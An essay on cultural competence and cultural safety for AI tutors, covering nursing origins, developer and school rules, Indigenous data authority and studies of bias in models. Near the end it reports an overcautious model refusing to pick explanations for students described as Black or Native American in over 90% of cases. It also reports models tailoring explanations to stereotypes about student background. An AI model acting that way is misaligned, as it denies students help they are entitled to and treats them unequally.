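# Cultural safety and cultural competence in AI tutors

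## What cultural competence and cultural safety mean in teaching

An AI tutor is a language model set up to teach a student through dialogue, usually with hints and questions instead of finished answers. The same underlying model may teach students from many cultural backgrounds, across several countries or within one classroom. Two standards for judging how a tutor treats these students come from health and social care. Cultural competence means the knowledge, attitudes and skills needed to work well with people from other cultural backgrounds. Cultural safety, which comes from New Zealand nursing, requires providers to examine their own power and bias, and the people they serve judge whether they were respected. Culturally responsive teaching, a tradition from education, uses students' own knowledge, language and experience as a resource while keeping academic expectations high. These ideas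 overlap, but a tutor can meet one and fail another.

### How an AI tutor works

The tutor runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any given text plausibly. How it teaches depends mostly on the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or school gives the model before the student writes anything. A typical system prompt states the subject and year level, forbids giving the answer before the student has tried, and requires scaffolding, which means breaking a task into steps or questions that let the student do the reasoning. Some published rules for AI tutors now add cultural requirements to these instructions.

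The conversation then runs in a loop. Each time the student writes a message, the software sends the model the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message. The model produces a reply, which the software adds to the conversation. Unless the developer has built in some form of memory, the model receives nothing from earlier sessions.

Information about the student's background can enter that loop in two ways. A stated cue is an explicit description, such as the line "the student is an immigrant" in the system prompt. An implied cue is a detail from which the model may guess the student's background, such as a name, a dialect, or a passing mention of a festival. A classroom teacher has much more to go on, including the student's face and perhaps experience teaching an older sister.

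The student usually cannot see the system prompt. The tutor picks the next question, marks the answer, and controls how much help the student gets and when.

### Cultural competence

Curtis, Jones and colleagues reviewed 59 articles on cultural competence and cultural safety in *Why cultural safety rather than cultural competency is required* (2019). One of the earliest and most cited definitions of competence they found comes from a 1989 American report by Cross and colleagues on services for minority children with severe emotional disturbances. Cross and colleagues defined competence as behaviours, attitudes and policies that fit together and let an agency, or the professionals in it, work effectively in cross-cultural situations.

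They also place cultural competence on a scale. It runs from cultural destructiveness, meaning policies that destroy a culture and harm its members, to cultural proficiency, where an agency does research and develops new approaches based on culture. "Cultural blindness", the belief that colour and culture make no difference and that all people are the same, falls in between. Software can easily reflect this belief. If a tutor gave every student identical responses, comparing the transcripts would reveal no bias, but its makers would still fall short of competence on this scale.

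The 1989 wording covered agencies and policies. Many later definitions narrowed the idea to an individual practitioner's knowledge of other groups' beliefs and habits. The medical educators Kumagai and Lypson, whom Curtis and colleagues quote, wrote in 2009 that "cultural competency is not an abdominal exam", complaining that this narrowing turned competence into something a doctor learns once and then performs.

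### Cultural safety

The phrase "cultural safety" dates from 1988, when Irihapeti Ramsden, a Māori nurse and teacher, organised a hui (a gathering) for New Zealand's Department of Education on recruiting and retaining Māori nursing students. In *Cultural Safety and Nursing Education in Aotearoa and Te Waipounamu*, Ramsden (2002) writes that a shy first-year student from Christchurch Polytechnic stood up in front of more than a hundred people. The student said that graduates had to show legal safety, ethical safety, safe practice and a safe knowledge base, "but what about Cultural Safety?" *Te Rōpū Kawa Whakaruruhau*, a page from Ara, as the polytechnic is now called, identifies her as Hinerangi Mohi but describes her as a second-year student.

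Ramsden adopted the term with the student's permission. Her early documents covered the safety of Māori who trained and worked as nurses and of Māori who received care. From 1992, a fifth of the state registration examinations for nurses and midwives dealt with the subject.

Some nursing schools took all this as a call for more knowledge about Māori. They had students memorise prayers in Māori and tested them on the prayers, or taught them songs and dances. Moana Jackson, whom Ramsden interviewed for the thesis, wanted nurses to "treat my mother properly if she's unwell" and did not particularly want nurses who could sing waiata (songs).

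Ramsden saw a more scholarly form of the same mistake in transcultural nursing, the American nurse Madeleine Leininger's theory that nurses should study the customs of other groups to predict what their patients will need. Ramsden objected that this treats the nurse's culture as normal and the patient's as exotic, when to the patient it is the nurse's culture that seems exotic. She also pointed out that colonisation had cut many urban Māori off from Māori tradition, so a nurse who was expert in that tradition could do little for them and might well humiliate them. Her other practical objection was that a list of customs leaves out income, class and history, which have a lot to do with who falls ill.

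Ramsden described cultural safety as "about the nurse rather than the patient". The nurse examines the attitudes and power she brings to the encounter, and the patient decides whether the service is safe to approach and use. Ramsden chose the word "safety" because it is subjective, which leaves that decision with the patient. Culture here includes age, gender, sexuality, occupation and social class as well as ethnicity, and Ramsden treated any meeting of nurse and patient as bicultural, even when the two share an ethnic background.

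### The argument for safety over competence, and its revision

Curtis and colleagues wrote their 2019 review to advise the Medical Council of New Zealand, which regulates doctors. Māori receive less care and poorer care than other New Zealanders. They attributed this to unequal power, bias, institutional racism and the unfair distribution of things like income and housing, rather than to a lack of information about Māori culture. They argued that training that supplies cultural information therefore does not address these causes. It can also do harm by marking some patients out as "other", encouraging doctors to apply generalisations to individual patients, and leaving doctors confident that they have done all they need to. They accepted that practitioners need some knowledge of other cultures, but objected to calling that knowledge cultural safety.

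Their definition requires professionals and their organisations to examine their own culture and biases, and to hold themselves accountable for care that is safe "as defined by the patient and their communities" and as measured by progress towards health equity. If the definition were applied to teaching, these two measures could easily give different results. Students might feel respected by a tutor that praises everything and teaches them little, but that tutor would not meet the definition, because it requires both.

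The review argues about causes and does not test whether training in cultural safety works better than training in cultural competence. It leaves the effectiveness of tools to a later paper. Competence training has a mixed record, according to Dudgeon, Ryder and colleagues (2024) in *Truth telling and truth witnessing*. For now, the choice between the two approaches rests more on the review's argument about causes than on measured results.

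Six years later, the same seven authors revised their position in *Refining the definitions of cultural safety, cultural competency and Indigenous health* (Curtis, Loring and colleagues, 2025). Regulators had adopted the 2019 definition and dropped competence altogether. The Medical Council, for example, had replaced its statement on cultural competence with one on cultural safety. The authors had not intended this, and they now hold that practitioners need both. They redefine competence as awareness that people hold different beliefs and worldviews, together with the ability to adjust one's practice to them. They define safety as the analysis of how power and privilege are distributed and how this affects care. They concede that the difference may seem subtle.

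Other changes matter more for an AI tutor. The new definition of safety explicitly mentions power and privilege, which the 2019 text only implied. The new text also puts more emphasis on organisations, because most adopters had treated cultural safety as a duty of individual staff. Practitioners can no longer rely on self-reflection alone as evidence, and also need feedback from patients and colleagues and data on outcomes. Finally, the new text separates cultural safety and cultural competence from Indigenous health. People of every culture are owed both, and Indigenous peoples have further rights beyond them.

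The wording is still disputed in New Zealand, where the idea of cultural safety began. When the Medical Council consulted on new drafts in early 2026, the Māori doctors' association Te ORA protested in its *Feedback on draft cultural competence and cultural safety statements* (2026) that the draft had taken power and privilege back out and blurred cultural competence and cultural safety together. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Consultation* (2026) records 8,587 submissions and a decision to leave the 2019 statement in effect until new secondary legislation replaces it. Nurses have meanwhile moved back towards the idea's Māori origins. Kamo and Huntington (2026), in *Weaving together the strands*, explain that the Nursing Council replaced its 2011 guidelines partly because kawa whakaruruhau, the Māori form of cultural safety, had got lost in a version meant for everyone. A developer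 who promises a "culturally safe" tutor therefore has to say which version of cultural safety they mean.

Some AI researchers use "cultural safety" in another sense. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) defines it as a language model's ability to maintain safety and respect across cultural contexts, and treats knowledge of particular cultures as its necessary foundation. This is close to the view that Ramsden rejected, and the paper's own results don't fit it well. The researchers found no significant correlation between what models knew about cultures and how safe their replies were. Cases with more than 80 per cent of the knowledge questions right even scored slightly lower on safety than cases with under 20 per cent. A reader of Ramsden would have expected this lack of correlation, but the researchers treat it as a defect to repair by tying replies more closely to cultural knowledge.

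Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, are also sceptical of knowledge as the goal. They use a thought experiment to argue that knowing about cultures is not what makes a model useful across them, since it will encounter some that are new to it. In their view, it needs "meta-cultural competence", a more general capacity for dealing with cultural difference. That may well be a better target for engineers than a larger store of facts, but it is still the provider's skill and does not by itself give the user any say.

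### Culturally responsive teaching

In *Toward a Theory of Culturally Relevant Pedagogy* (1995), Gloria Ladson-Billings proposed three criteria for culturally relevant teaching, drawing on a study of eight teachers who had a record of success with African American students. The criteria are that students succeed academically, develop or keep cultural competence, and learn to question the social order they live in.

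For Ladson-Billings, cultural competence is something students gain. They do well at school while keeping their connection to their own culture and language. In the health literature, the term describes the professional. An AI tutor might therefore be competent in the second sense, handling every reference to a student's culture correctly, and still fail Ladson-Billings's criterion if the student came away believing that what she knows from home has no place in schoolwork. One teacher in the study taught poetry through rap lyrics that the children brought in, working from the lyrics' literal and figurative meanings to rhyme scheme and alliteration. The children learned the standard terms of literary analysis from material they already knew well.

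Geneva Gay's *Culturally Responsive Teaching* (2000) focuses on teaching methods that use the cultural knowledge, prior experience and frames of reference of ethnically diverse students to make lessons more relevant and effective for them. Django Paris, in *Culturally Sustaining Pedagogy* (2012), doubted that being "relevant" and "responsive" was enough, since a teacher could be both while using the home culture as a bridge to the school's and then leaving it behind. Paris wanted schools to sustain students' languages and cultures as a goal in itself. An AI tutor that explains ratios through a student's family recipes would satisfy Gay, but Paris would also want to know how a year of such sessions affected the student's way of speaking.

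This tradition insists on academic success as well as comfort, a distinction that nursing had less reason to make explicit. A patient who feels at ease is more likely to come back, and there is seldom a reason to make care harder. Students, however, learn partly from problems that they find uncomfortable. The insistence on academic success is meant to prevent a tutor from making a student comfortable by asking less of her.

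### Equal quality and fitting difference

Cultural competence and cultural safety in teaching involve two separate demands. The first is that every student should get teaching of the same quality, with equally accurate and complete explanations, equally demanding questions, and equally honest corrections. The second is that teaching should be adapted to particular students where that helps them. Ramsden included both demands when she asked for care "respective rather than irrespective" of the things that make people who they are.

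Suppose a tutor asks two students which number is larger, 3.125 or 3.5, and both answer 3.125. One thinks that a decimal with more digits must be bigger, since 125 is more than 5. The other went to school in Brazil, where a full stop separates thousands and a comma marks the decimal, so she read the first number as three thousand one hundred and twenty-five. If the tutor gives both students the same clear explanation of tenths and hundredths, it treats them identically but addresses only the first student's misunderstanding, because the Brazilian student has understood tenths and hundredths for years.

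Now suppose the tutor explains the notation because the student has a Portuguese surname. This suits the student from Brazil. But it fails a student with the same surname who grew up in Ohio and really does believe that longer decimals are larger, because the tutor talks about punctuation and leaves the misconception uncorrected. Adapting to the surname was meant to make the teaching fit, but it made the teaching worse for this student.

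A good teacher would probably ask every student to read 3.125 aloud. This takes one turn, and the teacher can then respond to what each student said instead of to a guess about her. Ramsden's preference for negotiating with patients over making predictions about them is much the same idea.

If a tutor is told that a student is new to English and answers her in shorter sentences, the change may be considerate, or it may leave out much of the mathematics. Knowing that two students received different replies is not enough to tell which. Someone has to check whether the shorter answer keeps the reasoning, which an outsider can do by comparing the texts, and whether the change suited the student, which is hard to find out without asking her.

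### What carries over to software

Some of these standards' requirements are fairly easy to apply to AI tutors. A language model can draw on a great deal of information about customs and school systems. A system prompt can also tell the model to check itself, for instance by looking for assumptions about the student that the conversation doesn't support before it replies. The model can follow this instruction, and its replies may improve.

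That falls well short of the self-examination Ramsden had in mind, in which nurses come to recognise their own social conditioning and their power over the person in front of them. Curtis and colleagues no longer accept even a human practitioner's reflection as sufficient evidence, and there is little reason to accept a program's reflection either. Kamo and Huntington, who helped write the new nursing guidance, tell nurses that they will find cultural safety in what they do the next day, not in the document. Similarly, an AI tutor's cultural safety is better judged by how it teaches than by a paragraph in its system prompt.

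A more basic objection is that cultural safety is a relation between people and so cannot be a property of a model. This objection came up in the Relational Futures project at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. The researchers showed Indigenous participants an "AI Elder", made with AI as a provocation, and asked what it would mean to build AI around care and responsibility to community. The participants wanted to know who that Elder would speak for and who it would answer to. The researchers concluded that people trust Elders because of their relationships, responsibilities and accountability over time, and that an AI system cannot carry obligation in that way.

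Dudgeon and colleagues describe what building the relation can involve. Five Noongar Elders and six non-Aboriginal researchers in Perth met for eight workshops of about four hours each over three months to share stories, art and meals. The researchers came away questioning their own assumptions, and the Elders described an experience of cultural respect. The group was tiny and all its members co-wrote the paper, so it is weak evidence that the method works in general. It is still a useful description of the process, though hardly any of that process could be written into a system prompt.

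An Elder is the hardest case. A fractions tutor claims no authority over anyone's culture, but it has no standing in the student's community, and if it belittles her, no relative or neighbour can raise it with the tutor.

The best reply to the objection is that the duty falls on the institution that deploys the tutor. The 2019 definition already includes organisations as well as professionals. A school chooses the model, writes or approves the system prompt, decides which facts about students go into it, and can switch the tutor off. These are uses of power by identifiable people, who can examine and answer for them. Ramsden's wording allows this, because the patient judges the service, and a service can include a machine. The school can ask students and families whether the tutor treated them with respect, perhaps through a standing panel of learners, and can compare what different groups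 of students learned from it.

The reply seems right but incomplete, and it changes what anyone can claim about a tutor's safety. When a student reports that a tutor's answer demeaned her, the answer was unsafe for her, whatever the model's benchmark score. But nobody can infer from a thousand acceptable replies to other students that the model is safe for the next one. A school that buys a finished product also often cannot retrain the model and may not be allowed to read the vendor's system prompt, so it may have the least control over what the tutor writes even though it is closest to the student. Responsibility then has to be divided between the school, the vendor and the company that trained the model, and the New Zealand definitions, written for doctors and hospitals, do not cover how to divide it.

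## How the requirement is written down, and by whom

Cultural requirements for an AI tutor can come from four sources. The company that trains the model sets general rules for its behaviour. The firm or ministry that builds the tutoring product adds instructions, and a school can add its own in the system prompt. Governments and international bodies set standards for the people who make or buy the product. Many of these documents mention culture, bias or diversity, but hardly any specify what a tutor should do when a student's background comes up.

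### The model developers' rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come second, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model and then requests from the user. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. In a tutoring product, the vendor or school writes as the developer and the student writes as the user, so the vendor's or school's instructions in the system prompt take priority over the student's requests.

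One root rule, on fairness, is that the model should ignore irrelevant details about people and apply the same standards to similar cases. In OpenAI's example, a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem twice, once as Mike's and once as Maria's, and asks for a score out of 5. The model breaks the rule if it gives Mike's proof a 5 and Maria's a 4.5.

Respect for traditions comes under a weaker rule, a default about objectivity. On factual questions, the model should favour the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, it should set out laws, norms and differing cultural perspectives without taking a side. When it describes a less mainstream tradition, it should give context and represent the group with respect. OpenAI's example is the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why communities value jirgas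 and mentions the criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards, without adding, as OpenAI's example of a bad answer does, that modern courts should probably replace them.

Because the two rules differ in rank, a developer can override the default on objectivity but not the fairness rule. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tells the model to oppose affirmative action. A tutoring company could likewise have its tutor discuss religion from a single standpoint. Models keep the text of a developer's instructions private by default, so the student might never learn why the tutor took that standpoint.

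OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later revisions, including principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 and clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises in August 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well the models follow them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to act in a way that people from many ethical traditions would recognise as "culturally savvy", a phrase they leave undefined. They note that what people consider appropriate on religious and political subjects varies between regions and cultures, but still ask for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics. A more concrete default is that Claude answers in the user's language, not that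 of the business that deployed it. The business can change this and can turn off the default of giving balanced perspectives, but it cannot have Claude give users false information that could deceive them.

Askell and colleagues prefer judgement to rules because rules fail to anticipate every situation, and training a model on even a narrow rule can change its behaviour broadly. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might also learn to put covering itself ahead of the person's needs. A tutor trained to ask every student about her heritage could go wrong in a similar way. They accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. This is a serious drawback for a school, because a teacher reading a transcript has no agreed way to mark it for cultural competence.

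### Product and school instructions

Google built its LearnLM teaching models around five principles: inspire active learning, manage cognitive load, adapt to the learner, stimulate curiosity, and deepen metacognition (students' awareness of their own thinking). None of them mentions culture. Adapting to the learner could include adapting to their culture, but a developer could satisfy that principle by adjusting only to what the student knows and wants to learn.

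Estonia has gone further than most countries in adapting a general product for its schools. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches. The education ministry leads the programme through the AI Leap Foundation, and OpenAI says it reaches more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that University of Tartu researchers worked with OpenAI to make the tool ask students questions instead of simply answering theirs. In the same article, Ivo Visak of AI Leap says students use AI tools like diaries and mix schoolwork with personal matters, so he wants the tool to direct a student in trouble to the 112 emergency line and Estonian youth services.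 Advice to call 911 would be useless in Estonia.

These changes are sensible, but they fit the product to a country as a whole. Estonia has a large Russian-speaking minority, and a tutor can match the national curriculum perfectly and still serve those students badly.

OpenAI also says that localised versions may differ in wording and tone but must give users the same facts with the same balance. If local law requires the company to leave something out, the reply must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. These commitments cover the products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. The company only encourages outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them. Those administrators seem to include schools using ChatGPT Edu, so the protection is weakest where AI tutors are most likely to be used.

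A school's system prompt can be more specific than any of this, since the school knows which languages its students speak and which festivals they miss class for. If the school writes nothing about culture, the tutor relies on the vendor's instructions and the model's defaults.

### Public standards

England's Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025 and revised them as standards a year later. They cover areas such as filtering, monitoring, privacy and testing. The revision added cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation, but the standards have no separate heading for culture.

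The *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools* (2023) is more explicit. It asks schools to use these tools in ways that expose students to diverse perspectives, avoid reinforcing bias, and respect the cultural rights of different groups. It names Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, the rights of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples over heritage such as stories, designs and traditional knowledge. UNESCO's *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023) places more responsibility on suppliers. It recommends that governments require training data in many languages, including local and Indigenous ones, and check systems for discrimination against marginalised groups.

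The European Union's AI Act has legal force but covers less. It classes an educational system as high-risk if it decides admissions, evaluates learning outcomes, assesses the level of education a person should receive, or watches for cheating in tests. Evaluation counts even when it only serves to steer the student's learning. A tutor that marks answers and picks the next unit from the result is therefore probably high-risk, while one that just explains things on request may not be. Makers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. These duties, which the EU has postponed to December 2027, do not require a tutor to treat anyone's traditions with respect.

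### What the skill consists of

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) draws on research about human cognition to divide the abilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 subskills. One of the domains is cultural competence, which has five subskills. The study also maps 15,934 papers on language models from four large AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. Only 95 of them, or 0.6 per cent, studied cultural competence directly.

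| Subskill | What it asks of a practitioner | Papers covering it, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cultural self-reflexivity | Find and reduce one's own cultural assumptions, biases and use of power | 59 at most |
| Contextual cultural knowledge integration | Apply accurate knowledge of particular groups without stereotyping, and recognise differences within them | 95 |
| Adaptive communication | Adjust wording, complexity and manner to the person's preferences | 59 |
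| Culturally responsive practice adaptation | Change assessments, plans and goals to fit the person's values without lowering professional standards | 60 |
| Power-conscious engagement | Recognise unequal authority and share it through joint decisions | 59 at most |

Fang and colleagues report counts only for the three most frequent subskills, so the other two can have at most 59 papers each. The counts are approximate, because language models labelled the papers and two human experts reviewed a sample of 50. The papers also come from four conferences, so education journals are not covered. Even so, every paper on cultural competence dealt with cultural knowledge, the part that Ramsden thought nurses overrated. Self-examination and power got less attention. In the terms Curtis and colleagues now use, those two subskills belong to cultural safety.

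The definitions come from clinical work. They use the terms "service users" and "health-related norms", and the communication skill includes eye contact and personal space, which don't apply to a text-based tutor. Someone has to adapt the definitions before they can guide teaching.

A checklist for human tutors is closer to the work of an AI tutor. In *Culturally Relevant and Inclusive Tutoring Sessions*, the National Student Support Accelerator (NSSA) at Stanford University tells tutors to have students introduce themselves first, and then to pronounce each name exactly as the student does. It also tells them to keep expectations high for everyone, remove material that reinforces stereotypes, and use references specific to the student, "not just what's broadly popular". Tutors are also expected to examine their own biases and build habits to correct them. A language model can follow much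 of this, although without memory it has to get to know the student again each session. Even in this list, some items are easier to check than others, since an observer can hear whether a tutor said a name correctly but not whether he reflected on his beliefs about family.

### Five clauses an observer could mark

Suppose a school's system prompt tells the tutor to "respect the student's culture". Two teachers reading the same transcript could easily disagree about whether it did. The school might replace the sentence with these clauses:

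1. The tutor does not attribute to the student a nationality, religion, language or custom that she has not mentioned and the school has not supplied.
2. When the student brings up something from home that bears on the task, the tutor uses it or asks about it in its next reply.
3. An adapted explanation or problem keeps the learning goal, the steps of reasoning and the difficulty of the standard version.
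4. The tutor gives the accepted answer on questions of fact, and describes a belief or practice without mocking it or ruling on its worth.
5. When the student objects to how the tutor has described her or her background, the tutor stops, and tells her whom at the school she can also tell.

An observer can check most of these rules with only the transcript and a record of what the school told the tutor. A tutor that explains Brazilian decimal notation to a girl from Ohio because of her Portuguese surname breaks the rule against attributing a background. If another student writes that her teacher in São Paulo used a comma in place of the decimal point, and the tutor just repeats its explanation of tenths, it breaks the rule against ignoring something from home that bears on the task. Without that rule, a tutor could pass by never mentioning culture. To check that an adapted problem is as hard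 as the standard one, the observer needs to compare both versions.

Critical self-reflexivity has no separate clause because a transcript can show only its effects. The five clauses are also a minimum, so a student may feel belittled by a tutor that met them all. Under the New Zealand definition of cultural safety, her judgement outweighs the observer's marks.

### A family tradition and the science curriculum

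A fourteen-year-old is revising evolution. She tells the tutor that her family believes God created people as they are now, and asks whether she has to say that her family is wrong.

Many teachers would ask the student to explain natural selection and the evidence for it, but not to renounce her belief. OpenAI's defaults take roughly this approach. The model may explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but it should not condemn the theory wholesale or try to persuade the user. Some science teachers would object that this gives up too much. If the tutor keeps saying "for the exam, you need to write", the student may conclude that science is a set of phrases for pleasing examiners.

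According to Askell and colleagues, Claude does not deceive anyone by answering accurately within a framework that is clear from the context. It can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the user can still ask. A tutor can likewise explain what a creation story means to the people who hold it. But it would mislead students if it presented evolution as just the biologists' story, because a biology lesson makes claims about what happened. If a student asks outright whether humans evolved, the tutor should tell her that the evidence is overwhelming. Askell and colleagues consider it a breach of honesty to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy.

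Her parents may object to the whole conversation, and courts have differed on how far schools must accommodate such objections. European human rights law obliges states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in education, but in *Kjeldsen v. Denmark* (1976) the European Court of Human Rights allowed compulsory sex education, provided that schools conveyed the information objectively and did not indoctrinate. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the US Supreme Court sided with families who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with LGBTQ characters. An AI tutor complicates matters because parents can read a textbook and meet a teacher, but they rarely see what a tutor wrote to their daughter. Showing them the transcripts would fix that, but it would also expose a girl who had asked the tutor about her own doubts.

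The clauses cover most of this case. The tutor teaches evolution accurately and at full difficulty, addresses her question, and doesn't judge her family. They work less well when the tradition is itself an observation. Suppose a student's grandfather says the river floods after a certain tree flowers, while the worksheet says it floods in April. He may well be right. A tutor that relies on "the accepted answer" would defend the worksheet, so the clause should require what the evidence supports. The tutor might suggest that the student check the flood records.

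### Problems "for my Somali students"

A maths teacher asks the tutor for ten ratio problems "for my Somali students". The simplest response is to write them. The teacher, unlike the tutor, knows the class, and NSSA recommends culturally relevant examples in practice tasks. A lecture about stereotyping would insult a teacher who is probably trying to do what the research on culturally responsive teaching recommends.

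But a tutor learns very little from the word "Somali". The students may have arrived from Mogadishu last year, grown up in a refugee camp in Kenya, or been born in Minneapolis to parents who were also born there. A tutor that knows only their nationality is likely to use stereotypes, such as examples about camels. NSSA's advice to prefer references specific to the student is a reason to ask the teacher what these students do at weekends and whether they need help with English.

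Others would object to sorting homework by ethnicity at all. If the Somali students get one worksheet and everyone else gets another, classmates will notice, and some of the Somali students may hate it. A fairness rule that requires models to ignore irrelevant details could support this view, since ethnicity is irrelevant to ratios. But familiarity with a problem's setting may well affect whether a student can get started. The objection is stronger against separate worksheets than against varied settings, and the teacher could avoid most of it by giving the whole class the same worksheet with a mix of settings.

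Askell and colleagues suggest imagining a thousand people sending the same message, because a model's way of answering is more like a policy than a single choice. If a thousand teachers sent this one, most would probably want familiar settings, some would want simpler English, and a few would expect less of these students and want easier sums. A reasonable policy would be to write a few problems at the normal difficulty, set in ordinary places such as a shop, a kitchen or a football club, and ask one question about the class before writing the rest. This would serve nearly all the teachers without giving the last group easier sums.

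The case also shows a gap in the clauses. They let the tutor use the students' background because the school supplied it, even though none of the students has mentioned it. A teacher's description seems enough for drafting material that the teacher will read first, but it is a poor basis for greeting a student as Somali, because she may not want the tutor to bring it up. The first clause therefore needs a second sentence saying that information from the school may shape the tutor's material, but that the tutor does not mention it to the student until she does.

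### Who has authority to write the clauses

OpenAI's ranking determines which instruction the software follows when instructions conflict, but not who ought to decide, and it doesn't include parents or communities. A mother who dislikes how the tutor describes her religion can type a complaint as a user, which the system prompt outranks, or persuade the school to change the prompt.

Developers have a good claim to set the minimum requirement, because only they train the model and because a fairness rule that no customer can switch off protects students whose schools might not protect them. They have a much weaker claim to decide what respect requires, since a few companies would be deciding for most of the world. OpenAI has tried asking the public in pilot studies with about 1,000 people, but it admitted that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

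States can claim a democratic mandate, and they already write the curriculum. But minorities have often needed protection from the state's idea of culture. Well into the twentieth century, teachers in New Zealand's state schools punished children for speaking Māori. Schools know their students better than a ministry does and can change a system prompt in an afternoon, but few have staff with the time or training to write one well. Parents know their own child, but they disagree with one another and sometimes with the child. A community can speak about its own stories and language with an authority the others lack, if it is clear who speaks for it. A mosque committee, a Somali women's group and the students might each give a school different advice.

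It seems best for different bodies to write different parts of the requirement. The law and the developer can guarantee equal treatment and factual accuracy, and the state can decide what students must learn. The school can write the rest with students and families, and revise it when they complain. For material that belongs to a community, the community must give permission before anyone else drafts requirements.

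### Indigenous authority over data and language

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, set out that last kind of authority. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Alliance wrote the principles to complement the FAIR principles of open science, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share but doesn't cover who has the right to share it or who benefits.

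CARE applies to ordinary decisions in a school. Suppose an elder tells a story to one class, and the teacher adds it to the tutor's system prompt so that students can discuss it. This sends the story to the vendor and probably to the company that runs the model. The community may restrict who hears the story, or in which season. Under CARE, the community should have decided whether to share it this way. Neither the teacher's good intentions nor one student's consent can replace the community's permission, because the story belongs to the group.

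None of the five clauses covers this, because they all concern a conversation with one student. The school also needs a rule that staff may not put a community's stories, recordings or language data into the tutor without permission from a body that the community recognises.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has exercised this authority over a whole technology. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of spoken Māori in ten days, as Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. The station used the recordings to build its own speech recognition for Māori. It kept control of the data and drew up a licence, based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, that lets others use the data only for purposes that benefit Māori. The contributors knew the station, and their relatives could go and argue with its staff. Canada's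 FirstVoices platform similarly lets each First Nation decide what the public can see of its dictionaries and recordings.

Control over one collection does not stop others from gathering the same language elsewhere. When OpenAI released its speech recogniser Whisper in 2022, the training data included 1,381 hours of audio labelled as Māori, several times what Te Hiku had collected. Members of Te Hiku's team objected in a 2023 article that people outside the community had again taken Māori data and decided how to use it. But if Māori speakers keep their best recordings out of commercial models, the tutor that a school buys may understand their children less well. Under CARE, the community decides whether to share its recordings, but it can only do so if companies ask before they collect them.

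## How a student's described background changes explanations and written feedback

Researchers can easily test whether a model follows OpenAI's rule that Mike and Maria deserve the same score for the same proof. In a paired-profile test, they repeat one task many times and change only the student's described background, so any systematic difference in the replies comes from that change. They have run such tests on explanations, comments on essays, marks, and advice about students' futures. Most of the models treated some groups differently, sometimes favourably, and the groups affected were not always the ones a reader would expect.

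### How a label changes what the model writes

A language model writes a reply one small piece of text at a time. At each step it calculates how probable each possible next piece is, given all the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. That text includes any description of the student in the prompt. Teachers who write to English learners probably mention verbs and spelling more than other teachers do, and models learn from writing like theirs. Adding "the student is an English language learner" therefore makes "verb" and "spelling" more probable, even if the essay has no more mistakes than other students' essays. Each new word also affects the next, so a comment that starts with spelling tends to keep discussing it.

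The difficulty of an explanation can shift in the same way. If a prompt describes the student only as "low-income", the model has no evidence of what the student knows. It uses the kind of wording that accompanied such descriptions in its training text, so it bases the difficulty on a stereotype about the group.

In several experiments, the description of a student's background still affected the model's responses when the model had better information, such as the student's own essay. This suggests that the description did more than make up for missing information. Students from poorer families do score lower on average, so a tutor with nothing else to go on might start at a slightly lower level. But students within any income group differ greatly, and the tutor could ask a question first.

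Developers train models against open prejudice, but this removes only part of the problem. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still have implicit biases, as can people who believe in equality. A model may reject the claim that poor students are less able and still write simpler explanations for them.

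### Explanations at different levels

Much of this research uses a method from *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024), which consists of two tasks. In the ranking task, the model is given ready-made explanations of a subject at different levels, in random order, and picks the best one for a described student, such as "a low-income student". In the generation task, the model writes its own explanation, and software scores how hard the text is to read. The researchers tested 27 descriptions covering race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income, mainly on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

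Income made the largest average difference, and race and sex made the smallest. The direction of the difference could change with the task. GPT-4o picked harder texts for disabled students than for non-disabled students, but it wrote easier explanations for them. Weissburg and colleagues count both as bias because a text can be too hard or too easy for a student.

GPT-4o also changed the content of its explanations. For a low-income student, it explained exchange rates by describing a swap of apples for a friend's oranges, while it supposed that a high-income student might be involved in international business. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose any explanation in more than 90 per cent of cases for students described as Black or Native American, but in fewer than 20 per cent for every other group. Training the model to be careful about race probably caused these refusals, which would have left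 a real student without an explanation.

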